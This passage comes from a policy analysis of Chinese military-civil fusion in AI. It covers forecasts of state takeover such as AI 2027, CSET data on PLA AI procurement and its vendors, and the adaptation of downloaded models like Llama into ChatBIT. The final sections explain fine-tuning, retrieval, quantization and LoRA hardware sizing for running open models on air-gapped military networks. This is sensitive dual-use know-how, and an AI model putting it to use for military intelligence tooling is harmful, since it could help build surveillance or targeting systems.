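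Even then, Beijing might try coercion first. Kania and Laskai accept that the state can force a company to hand over a particular technology, but doubt that force can create the cooperation fusion needs, because a modern weapon has thousands of suppliers. Companies also find ways to comply badly, as Didi did when regulators demanded user data and it gave them printouts.

Their argument applies less well to AI models than to missiles. A model's parameters are files, and one company holds all of them, so a single forced transfer would give the PLA something it could use immediately. But the copied model would soon be out of date, and it would be harder to force the company's researchers to keep improving the model for military purposes.

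State ownership might not secure that effort either. Kania and Laskai cite studies finding that even state-owned enterprises do not always follow Party orders, and often comply only symbolically when they do. Fusion was meant to give the PLA an alternative to slow state-owned suppliers, but a nationalized DeepSeek could become another slow supplier.

On present evidence, the PLA's limited need explains the lack of direct help somewhat better than refusal by the developers does. No public record shows a frontier developer turning down a PLA request that Beijing cared about. The outcome of the visits to Zhipu, if it became known, could change this assessment.

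## The view that very powerful AI would require formal state control

The PLA may not need much help from frontier developers today, but that could change if AI became powerful enough to decide a war. Some forecasters expect *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, within a few years. They doubt that any government would leave it in private hands. Applied to China, their reasoning has four steps:

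1. Such AI would be valuable mainly if rivals lacked it.
2. Private companies publish their work, leak secrets and divide scarce chips among themselves.
3. Contracts and informal pressure cannot fix this.
4. The state would therefore take direct control.

Someone can accept this argument and still think that military-civil fusion works well for today's models. Forecasters mostly make the argument through stories about the future, which leave some of its premises unstated.

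### China's takeover in *AI 2027*

The best-known story is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leader, who has long distrusted software companies, gives in to hawks in the Party and begins to nationalize AI research.

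AI companies start by sharing information. Over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they pool their ideas, data and chips. The government builds a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with guarded housing for the researchers, and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.

The leader in this story acts because China is falling behind and its chips are scattered, not to stop a Chinese company from giving away a decisive weapon. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the step nationalization, but in that chapter it changes where researchers work and who gets the chips, and nobody buys DeepCent's shares.

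### The forecast and the events of 2026

The scenario gives dates, so it is possible to check.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | The forecasters still think this reasonable |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index, probably more in reality |
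| The government starts merging AI research | Mid-2026 | No public sign |
| One site gets over 80% of new AI chips | Mid-2026 | No public sign |
| Companies share unreleased models and divide up the work | End of 2026 | Developers still compete and raise their own money |
| China steals the leading American model | February 2027 | Not yet due |

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, assessed its own forecast in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) and called the mid-2026 chapter "more of a miss" than the one before it. The group admitted that its members were not China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects.

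They also estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its takeover begins about 15 months later. If political events slow in proportion to the technology, the takeover would have begun around September 2026 at 90% of the pace, and would begin around January 2027 at 70%. On that assumption, the forecast is late but not refuted. The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it, which leaves several more years for a takeover.

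Chinese companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence against an imminent merger. In June, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is usually defined as AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people. Zhipu planned to spend the proceeds of a stock listing on developing AGI too. In the autumn, Tencent and CATL invested large sums in DeepSeek, which they would probably not have done if they expected the state to take over the company within months.

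### What China specialists expect

The staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, wrote *China's Mythos Moment* in July 2026. The article presents scenarios in which Zhipu has built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of that ability. In one, Zhipu publishes the model as usual. In another, it gives the model to ministries and large companies first and to the public months later. In a third, the government keeps the model.

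If the government kept the model, officials would demand exclusive access to it, pay Zhipu well, and "persuade" rival developers to sign over their computing power. The public would get a weakened version. Researchers on government projects would surrender their passports. Zhipu would keep selling consumer products and would look like a normal company from the outside.

Three of the four staff members gave this outcome a 10 to 20% probability and thought a staged release much more likely. One of them argued that Xi had learned from the technology crackdown not to rely on the state for breakthroughs. The fourth, Irene Zhang, put the probability at 45%. China has a long history of secret strategic projects, and Zhang thinks a model would be easier to hide than the mines and factories of the Mao era. These are quick guesses by colleagues, and their wide range shows how little anyone knows about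 Beijing's intentions. If Zhang is right that outsiders would never find out, the lack of public signs in the table is weaker evidence against this outcome.

War might make formal state control more likely. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, which borrows the names OpenBrain and DeepCent, describes China pooling its resources to overtake the United States in a scenario where TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, has been destroyed. DeepCent keeps releasing models even in that scenario.

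The Cairo Review partly agrees with the forecasters. It calls a dangerous American breakthrough "perhaps the most important" trigger for harder measures by Beijing. *AI 2027* has a similar trigger, but the magazine expects Beijing to respond with regulation long before any seizure.

Mythos was a partial test. According to the same article, the US National Security Agency was reportedly using it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Chinese regulators then considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models, and in October the government proposed new export controls. In her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a warning that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, though it has not done so. Nobody has reported that the state took over a developer. The first response was regulation, as the Cairo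 Review predicted, though a more dangerous American model might provoke a stronger reaction.

Past policy is another reason to doubt the timing in *AI 2027*. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) find that the balance between control and growth shifts with Beijing's view of China's technological and economic position. After 2022, officials loosened control over technology companies because they thought China was behind, whereas in the scenario the same belief leads them to tighten it. Kokotajlo and colleagues could reply that a race to superintelligence is unlike an economic slump, and no earlier case settles the question.

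Specialists also disagree about whether China's leaders already take AGI seriously. Chan testified that they were more interested in spreading useful AI than in AGI. But Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, calls AGI a top priority of the Party's technology planners and points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with city and ministry backing. If Johnson is right, Beijing has pursued AGI for years without nationalizing private developers, so greater interest alone would not lead to a takeover.

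### How much exclusive possession would matter

The argument for keeping powerful AI from rivals depends on how fast a technical lead turns into power. The summary of AI 2027 describes AI that surpasses the best human researchers and speeds up AI research 25-fold. One month of work on better algorithms would then produce about as much progress as two years did before. A country a few months ahead could soon be impossible to catch, and AI 2027 forecasts that it would gain a decisive military advantage by default. A company that published such a system to win customers would give away its country's advantage.

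Critics think powerful AI would affect national power much more slowly. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to spread because whole economies and armies had to reorganize around them. On that view, the effect might not appear for ten years or more. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions whether the first country to build AGI would win a permanent advantage.

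Some influential Chinese advice does not treat exclusive possession of AI as the obvious goal. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di, a professor at Renmin University, wants the state to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, "even at a loss if necessary". Di is writing about the early stages of the competition, so the advice might not apply after the arrival of superintelligence.

Hacking is the clearest reason to keep a model secret. A software flaw is useful to an attacker only until the software's owner fixes it, and a published model would help the owner find it. But a Chinese model that only matched Mythos would give Beijing no capability that Washington lacked. In ChinaTalk's scenario of a secret model, Beijing therefore attacks weaker targets, including Paraguay, which it frightens into dropping its recognition of Taiwan. The security services would also want to keep the model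 from dissidents at home. These are real reasons to hold a model back, but they involve capabilities far short of superintelligence. The premise would fully apply to China only if a Chinese developer took the lead.

### Publication, theft and scattered chips

Chinese developers do publish their models, and ChinaTalk reports that Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both came out in 2026 with little apparent official scrutiny. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the race to AGI, *Situational Awareness*, had predicted that open models would fade, and a 2026 scorecard on the EA Forum counts that prediction as the essay's clearest miss.

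Publishing model weights is a business decision, however, and companies can reverse it without help from the state. Some Chinese developers have already started keeping models closed to make money, according to ChinaTalk. The more valuable a model becomes, the stronger the commercial reason to sell access to it and keep the weights private.

Theft is a harder problem to solve. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project judged that even Anthropic and OpenAI had weaker security than *AI 2027* had assumed OpenBrain would have by then. OpenBrain's security was supposed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Chinese developers may be no better protected, and state ownership might not help, since ChinaTalk describes the cybersecurity of Chinese state-owned enterprises as notoriously poor.

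The strongest part of this premise is that scarce chips are divided among rival developers, even though those developers share some investors. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* reports that Alibaba has invested in most of the leading labs, including MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot. But pooling their chips would not close the gap with the United States. Even in the scenario *AI 2027*, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power after months of sending most new chips to one site.

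### Orders as a substitute for ownership

The premise that only a takeover would work is the weakest of the four. A state can use orders to stop a company from publishing a model, restrict exports, vet the company's staff and decide who gets chips. In ChinaTalk's secret scenario, the government does nearly all of this to Zhipu without buying a share.

The American half of *AI 2027* gives the premise some support. When someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, the president's advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president instead adds security requirements to the company's contract, but these light controls fail to stop China from stealing the model. The White House then supervises OpenBrain more closely by putting military and intelligence personnel on its security team, but the company remains private.

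A better reason to think that orders might not be enough is that a developer cannot earn much from a model it may not sell. In ChinaTalk's staged-release scenario, Zhipu's shares disappoint when officials stall, because investors fear that the company will be limited to government customers. If secrecy lasted for years, the state would have to pay for nearly everything, and buying the company might be simpler than compensating its shareholders. But arms makers depend on government money without being owned by the government, and the Cairo Review expects American AI labs to become more like them. China could pay its developers in the same way.

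Officials would also have to know what to order. A ChinaTalk staff member points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government on AI also has a stake in the AI race. A private developer could play down its progress or keep its best people on commercial products. A state takeover would remove some of the motive for this, but officials would still depend on the same researchers to explain what the models can do.

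### Controlling a project without owning the company

The state could control a secret AI project while leaving the company that runs it in private hands, as in ChinaTalk's secret scenario. One staff member calls this nationalization, but it does not meet the definition used here because Zhipu's founders still run much of the company. The takeover in *AI 2027* comes much closer, because all the best researchers and most of the new chips end up belonging to a state-directed collective, which leaves the original companies' shareholders owning very little that matters.

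The Chinese state could also build AGI in its own institutions. The Beijing institute that Johnson describes is one example. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* covers another, a project involving the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the private company Huawei and a Wuhan development zone that is testing AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, instead of relying on ever-larger language models. If such an approach succeeded, the state would have its own AGI and less reason to want control of DeepSeek.

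Staffing is the main obstacle to a separate state project. Irene Zhang notes that China has few star AI researchers, that they know one another well, and that many have worked or studied abroad, which makes the security services wary of them. Zhang therefore imagines the government absorbing part of Zhipu instead of starting a secret laboratory. The first signs of such a takeover would be researchers no longer publishing or traveling and chips disappearing from the commercial market, and it might never appear in the company's shareholder records.

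## What the PLA buys from private AI vendors

Purchasing has the best public record of the fusion channels. The PLA openly advertises many of its smaller contracts, and CSET's researchers have collected thousands of the notices. Private companies win many of these contracts and sell the PLA drones, simulators, translation software and data tools. None of the private winners that the researchers discuss is a frontier developer, so the figures below describe the PLA's access to private technology companies in general, and only indirectly its access to DeepSeek or Zhipu.

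### How a purchase works

The PLA starts a public purchase by posting a notice on its procurement platform. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, almost all of which were one of four kinds. The PLA uses disclosures of procurement intent to tell companies about planned purchases, procurement announcements to set out what a unit wants, open tenders to invite bids from qualified companies, and requests for quotations to ask for prices.

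To qualify, a company then has to register as a military supplier. It also needs a secrecy clearance to handle classified projects and a production license to develop or make weapons. Many notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which Probasco and colleagues think shuts out some innovative newcomers. Requirements vary by product. A company selling office translation software may need little beyond registration, while one selling armed drones also needs the clearance and the license.

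Buyers often want delivery within three to six months of signing a contract. A small company with a nearly finished product can meet such a deadline more easily than a large one that would have to set up a new project. Reaching a contract can still be slow. An employee of a leading Chinese technology company, whose remarks appear on Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's website, complained of long procurement cycles and strict cost control.

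After choosing a supplier, the PLA publishes an award notice with the winner's name, the product and, in about three-quarters of cases, the price. If companies competed for the contract, the notice also lists up to three of the bidders. Sometimes the PLA chooses a single supplier without competition, and it states this in the notice.

Thousands of organizations bid for PLA contracts that are mostly small, perhaps partly because they hope for later work by invitation, which McFaul and colleagues count among the benefits of supplying the PLA. That later work stays out of public view, so public records probably miss much of what the most successful vendors sell. If the PLA wanted a frontier developer's help badly enough, it might skip public bidding and invite the developer directly.

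### Who won the contracts

For their September 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They picked out candidates with a long list of Chinese keywords, then classified each one twice, once by searching its title for more keywords and once by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, assess the notice. When the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

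Their definition of "AI-related" covered any non-medical purchase that might involve AI, including hardware such as autonomous vehicles, as well as data collection and labeling. A purchase with a word like "drone", "server" or "software" in its title could qualify. The dataset therefore probably includes a good deal of fairly ordinary equipment.

McFaul and colleagues found 3,789 organizations that had bid for contracts and 1,560 that had won at least one. Twenty-five organizations won 23% of the contracts. The study then focuses on the 338 organizations with two or more contracts, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent organizations. Of those 338, 243 were nontraditional vendors.

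| Type of repeat winner | Organizations | Contracts | Recorded value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The study does not state the first two figures for state-owned enterprises, but they follow from its other numbers. The averages cover only contracts with a published price.

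Private vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises received more money. Of the $387 million recorded for repeat winners, about 26% went to private vendors and 63% to state-owned enterprises, whose average contract was more than four times as large. Over half of the state-owned enterprises' total went to their research institutes. One of these, a China Electronics Technology Group institute in Nanjing, won $5.1 million, about 30 times the average private contract, to build a single big-data system.

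The 26% figure excludes about 1,200 organizations that won only one contract, because McFaul and colleagues did not classify them. These organizations received roughly $148 million. Private vendors' share of all recorded money would be 19% if none of them were private and 47% if all of them were. Three-quarters of the classified organizations with fewer than ten contracts were private, so the overall private share is probably somewhat above 26%.

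The PLA's published purchases are growing. The number of award notices rose about 20%, from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. The recorded value rose more slowly, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The full years are not comparable because some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing.

These sums are small. The notices that list prices total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. DeepSeek's second funding round in 2026 raised nearly 30 times the notices' total. A frontier developer would have little reason to reorganize its business around contracts of this size, though it might do so for larger ones that the PLA keeps secret.

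McFaul and colleagues do not claim that their dataset is representative. It has no classified contracts, and more than a quarter of the notices have no price. Classified contracts probably go disproportionately to state-owned enterprises, which have long handled such work, and some vendors counted as private probably have hidden state ties. Both would make the private share look larger than it is.

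The data are also weak evidence about major weapons, where McFaul and colleagues write that the state-owned conglomerates are still sheltered from competition.

### Four of the vendors

Most of the private contract winners are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount shareholders have committed to invest. The four described below are among the more prominent.

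iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts included a speech-processing and translation system and a system to support decision-making. The company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the speech-recognition company, until 2021. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners turned out to be iFlytek executives. The United States had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, after it played a key role in surveillance programs in Xinjiang and Tibet. Whatever the reason for the sale, it shows how easily a military supplier can end up formally separate from a better-known company while the same people benefit.

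PIESAT, a private-sector company listed on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology companies, works with satellite images and other remote-sensing data. It also sells software for recognizing targets and simulating combat. The PLA paid it $572,622 for a big-data analysis and AI system and $222,111 for a simulator to train drone operators. PIESAT has partnerships with several state-owned defense conglomerates, the PLA's traditional suppliers.

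Chengdu JOUAV Automation makes drones, including models that take off vertically, and reports customers in 40 countries. Most of its 12 contracts were for drones and related equipment. It also sells cameras, thermal sensors and software to process what they record. Defense One (2025) suggests that an untrained crew on a fishing boat could use such equipment to spot ships beyond the horizon at night, which would make the boat a useful scout for the navy. The article does not report that anyone has used it that way.

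Sichuan Tengden won six AI-related contracts, but its most important sale was of the TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system. They regard Tengden as a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion.

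Tengden is not very independent of the state, though. Its founder had been a deputy director at a state-owned aircraft design institute and helped design two fighter jets. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the company soon after it started in 2016. Tengden still counts as a nontraditional vendor, but its success is evidence that the state can create a new supplier with its own engineers and money, which is different from persuading an existing commercial company to work for the PLA.

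These four companies mostly sell things that a frontier developer doesn't make. iFlytek Digital's products overlap most with a frontier developer's, since a general-purpose language model can also translate and summarize. Even with all of DeepSeek's engineers in 2024, the PLA would still have needed someone else to build drones and process satellite images.

### What the PLA asks for

The requests in the 2026 CSET study show what the PLA wants in more detail than the awards do. Probasco and colleagues concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and found no requests for major weapons systems. Many budgets were small, which suggests to them that the PLA was experimenting and did not expect every project to succeed.

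A general-purpose language model could help with some of the requests. PLA units wanted to translate Ukrainian and English documents, extract text from foreign videos, and automatically produce weekly and monthly reports. They also requested a system that would predict political events from news and social media, and a language model that would collect information from across the internet on people the PLA might try to influence.

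Other requests have little to do with models like DeepSeek's:

- Algorithms to recognize submarines from sonar data
- Software to work out a satellite's orbit and track it more precisely
- A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- A security system for military sites with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones
- A library of fake video and audio, with source material in at least ten languages

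Nobody knows how the requests divide between these two groups. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count them by technique, because many notices were vague and others combined several techniques. Large language models are also improving at tasks that once required specialized software, so a count from 2024 would already be out of date.

The requests were surprisingly specific about sensitive subjects such as offensive cyber operations and satellite tracking. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published so much detail to reach companies outside the traditional defense industry. This is plausible, since the PLA could have given the same details privately to its usual suppliers. If they are right, the openness suggests that the PLA did not already know which private companies could help it.

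A request does not mean that the PLA bought anything, and the researchers could not tell whether any of these projects produced something the PLA now uses. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the PLA may publish more than one notice for the same project and may not publish the award at all. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withheld citations to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so other researchers cannot easily check the examples.

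Some private companies sell finished intelligence instead of software. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese firms, some with PLA links, were using AI and public data to track American carriers, bases and aircraft during the war with Iran. American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether the products were a real threat. The firms advertise publicly, but this does not establish that the PLA is a customer.

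### The ban on 100 Trust

Buying quickly from small companies also has risks for the PLA. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), an article for The Diplomat, the policy analyst Charles Sun described the rise and punishment of Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, an IT company in Taiyuan with 266 employees.

100 Trust looked like an ideal supplier. It had clearance for classified projects, did significant business with the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, and had won some of the PLA's largest contracts to build systems around DeepSeek's models. Its systems ran mainly on Huawei processors, and it advertised its Chinese-made components. The company said Xi Jinping had inspected its products three times.

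On February 8, 2026, the PLA's procurement platform published a penalty notice against 100 Trust. The procurement department of the Cyberspace Force, the PLA's cyber branch, had found that the company submitted falsified documents in a bid. The department banned the company, its legal representative, and the agent who handled the bid from all military procurement for one year.

Sun has two explanations for why companies like this one win contracts. The first is that American export controls have made Nvidia chips hard to get, so Chinese companies depend more on domestic computing power that the state influences, and military work lets them show loyalty. The second is that DeepSeek's models are free to download, so vendors compete mainly on how fast they can turn one into a working product. The second explanation fits the short deadlines in the CSET data well. The first is harder to test,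 because many Chinese companies use Huawei chips and have no known military contracts.

Sun's claim that private firms, not the state's defense industry, are doing "most of the delivering" in military AI is too strong. Private companies have won most of the DeepSeek integration contracts that the Jamestown Foundation's researchers examined, but among the repeat winners in CSET's data, state-owned enterprises received well over half of the money.

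Sun concludes from the falsified bid that "something is deeply wrong" with the PLA's AI procurement. A single case can't support this, especially since Sun calls such violations common, but it does support the weaker claim that contract counts are a poor measure of military capability. A vendor that lies to win a contract may also fail to deliver, and the award would still appear in a dataset like CSET's.

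State ownership would not necessarily prevent cheating. In November 2025 the PLA suspended four public universities from procurement in its Central Theater Command for coordinating their bids on two research projects, according to Asia Society (2025). Three of the four belong to the Seven Sons of National Defense. The PLA punished 100 Trust and the universities in much the same way, by temporarily refusing to buy from them.

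That penalty works because these organizations want military business. It would be a much weaker threat to a frontier developer that earned nearly all its money from civilian customers.

### Whether frontier developers are among the winners

McFaul and colleagues name about 30 winning organizations, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not among them. Their keyword lists included "large language model" and PanGu, the name of Huawei's model family, so their search should have easily caught a public contract for a general-purpose model. Only five of the repeat winners were based in Zhejiang, the home province of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

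This is decent evidence that frontier developers were not major public suppliers in 2023 and 2024, but it does not prove that they sold nothing. The study does not list all 1,560 winners, and a developer could have won a single contract or sold through a company whose ownership the researchers did not trace. The data also end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous.

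The three-year rule may have kept some developers out. DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in 2023 and would not have qualified for many contracts until 2026. But the PLA could still ask for their models, and Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek models in their data. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes further examples from the House committees' November report.

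| Developer | Founded | Example of a PLA request for its models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1999 | Servers for a command system that could run Qwen (January 2026) |
| Zhipu | 2019 | GLM models for a military office network (October 2024) |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Deployment of its language models (by the end of 2024) |
| Moonshot | 2023 | Kimi, among other models, on a network without internet access (May 2026) |

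In each case the PLA named a model it wanted, and an integrator could have installed it and kept the whole fee. Airbnb, which uses Qwen, told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

The rule cannot explain the absence of Alibaba and Zhipu, which were both old enough to bid. The PLA asked for Zhipu's models as early as October 2024, and people linked to a PLA cyber unit later visited the company's headquarters. According to IANS, the House committees have "moderate confidence" that those visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company. The committees presented the visits separately from the procurement records and have not identified a contract with Zhipu.

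Some companies are hard to classify as either vendors or frontier developers. iFlytek trains its own general-purpose language model, Spark, so iFlytek Digital's contracts may be the closest thing in the public data to a direct sale by a model developer. Huawei and Baidu also train large models and have much more money than the typical vendor. ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* suggests that they may be the only Chinese companies able to copy Palantir, the American defense-software company that sends its own engineers to work with customers. It cites a report that a team at one unnamed Chinese technology giant is already trying to do so.

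If that team succeeded, the PLA would get help from engineers at a company that trains its own models, which it cannot get by downloading a model. For now, the military AI companies that ChinAI lists are specialists. One is the Xiamen company 渊亭科技, which calls itself DataExa in English. China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes DataExa's military language model, Tianji, and its military version of the AI agent OpenClaw, MilClaw, which it launched in March 2026. DataExa also has civilian customers, including China's central bank. The PLA can therefore buy a language model built for military use without approaching a frontier developer, though such a model may be less capable than the best ones.

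Integrators also don't need to ask frontier developers for anything while the models are free to download. Direct contracts may therefore be scarce today because integrators can do without them, rather than because of the developers' attitudes toward the PLA.

### What would settle the question

The easiest test would be for CSET to check the names of all 1,560 winners and the losing bidders in its existing data against the subsidiaries and affiliates of the frontier developers. Even a losing bid would show that a developer wanted the work. Extending the search to 2025 and 2026 would cover the period after DeepSeek became famous and after the three-year rule stopped excluding it.

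Researchers could also follow individual requests, such as the one in October 2024 to put Zhipu's models on a military office network. They could find out whether anyone won that contract and, if the winner was an integrator, whether it paid Zhipu for a license or for technical support. Award notices name only the main contractor, so tracing any payment to Zhipu would probably require the integrator's own records or a former employee willing to talk.

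Company filings might also help. Zhipu trades publicly and Moonshot has filed for a listing, and investors in both would want to know about a large military customer. But filings often leave out customers' names, and a small contract would not show up. The developers could also answer the question themselves, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about military use of their models (Taipei Times, 2025).

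None of these methods can detect secret contracts. American intelligence agencies may know more about them, and the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee has a classified annex. If evidence of a direct sale emerges, what the PLA bought will matter more than the price. A standard license would make the developer an ordinary software supplier, but a contract for an unreleased model or custom training would give the PLA something it cannot get by downloading.

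## What the PLA can do with a downloaded model: Llama and ChatBIT

The best-known case of PLA researchers adapting a downloaded model is ChatBIT. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA, reported that they had built this question-answering tool from Llama, an American model made by Meta. Llama has since fallen well behind the best Chinese models, but the same method works with them too.

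### From download to working system

A published model is a set of files containing its parameters, also called weights. A military unit can download the files from a site such as Hugging Face, carry them on a portable drive to a network with no internet connection, and run the model there with free software. The developer can then neither see what anyone asks the model nor switch it off. If the unit used the developer's app instead, every question would go to the developer's servers.

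A general-purpose model contains little information about the PLA's terminology, procedures or secret records. A PLA unit can add this information in two ways. *Fine-tuning* means training the model further on examples of good answers, which changes its parameters. *Retrieval* leaves the parameters unchanged and uses a search program to find relevant passages in the unit's documents and add them to the user's question. Retrieval is better for facts that change daily, such as the position of a ship, and fine-tuning is better for fixed conventions, such as the format of an intelligence report.

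*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a design that combines retrieval with fine-tuning. In October 2024, a research institute of the arms maker NORINCO applied to patent an intelligence model based on ChatGLM, an open model family from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. The inventors proposed to gather public information, reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite imagery and technical data on weapons, and sort them into nine datasets. They would use these to build one collection for retrieval, with real-time updates, and another for fine-tuning, which military specialists would check.

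Connecting a model to sensors usually takes additional software, because a language model cannot interpret raw radar or sonar signals. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on one approach, also in October 2024. A user asks for information about a target, and a program that uses a language model identifies the satellite data the task involves, prepares the data and analyzes the target area. The patent application repeatedly mentions versions of Llama.

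Finally, the unit has to test how often the model invents facts, using questions whose answers the unit already knows, and then whether the model helps officers in an exercise. Haver did not assess whether either design works.

### How much hardware a model needs

The chips that run a model have to hold all its parameters in memory, so the size of the files largely determines the hardware:

memory in gigabytes (GB) = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

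A model with 13 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter needs 26 GB of memory, so it fits on a single data-center chip with 40 or 80 GB. A model with 671 billion parameters at 8 bits, the size of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, needs 671 GB. Eight 80 GB chips hold only 640 GB, so the larger model needs either eight larger chips or a second server. Both models also need some extra memory for the text they are processing.

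*Quantization*, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, saves memory and usually reduces quality only slightly. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model shrinks to 6.5 GB and can run on a good laptop.

| Model | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 16 | 26 GB | One data-center chip |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 671 billion | 8 | 671 GB | One server with eight 96 GB chips |
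| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 1 trillion | Mostly 4 | 595 GB | Two desktop computers with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | Mostly 4 | 1,560 GB | One server with eight 288 GB chips |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggested the desktop computers and put their price at $10,000 each. They would be slow with many users but could serve a small office. For Kimi K3, the formula gives 1,400 GB, somewhat less than the 1,560 GB Willison (2026) reports for the actual files, because the 4-bit format also has to store scaling factors and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision.

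Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 small networks called experts and uses 16 of them for each piece of text, according to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's information page for the model. Only 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes the model much faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next piece of text may use different experts.

The same page lists a compatible Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers cut off by American export controls could use Huawei's hardware instead. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights of this improved version, which is the same size, Huawei announced that its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems could run it. The chips in the Atlas A3 have about 128 GB of memory each, so the model would need at least 13 of them. They probably cost more than the PLA's average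 AI contract with a private vendor, about $170,000, but they are a small expense for a military.

Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model. The usual method stores about 16 bytes for every parameter, or roughly 208 GB for a 13-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this by freezing the original parameters and training two thin matrices beside each large one. A typical matrix in LLaMA-13B measures 5,120 by 5,120 and contains about 26 million numbers. Two LoRA matrices measuring 5,120 by 8 each contain about 82,000 numbers in total, or 0.3% as many. A university laboratory can use LoRA to adapt a small model on a single chip.

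### ChatBIT

Six researchers presented ChatBIT in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese defense journal in June 2024. They wanted a model to help analysts with open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence from public information, and thought existing language models made up too much to be used directly for this. Three of the six worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense, and one at Minzu University of China, a civilian university. The other two worked at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The paper lists a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

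The team fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects, collected from the internet. The paper's wording points to the first version of LLaMA, which was 16 months old when the paper came out. Meta had released two newer generations by then. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), the Reuters story that made ChatBIT famous, called the base model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (RSIS, 2025), from a Singapore institute, also names Llama 2.

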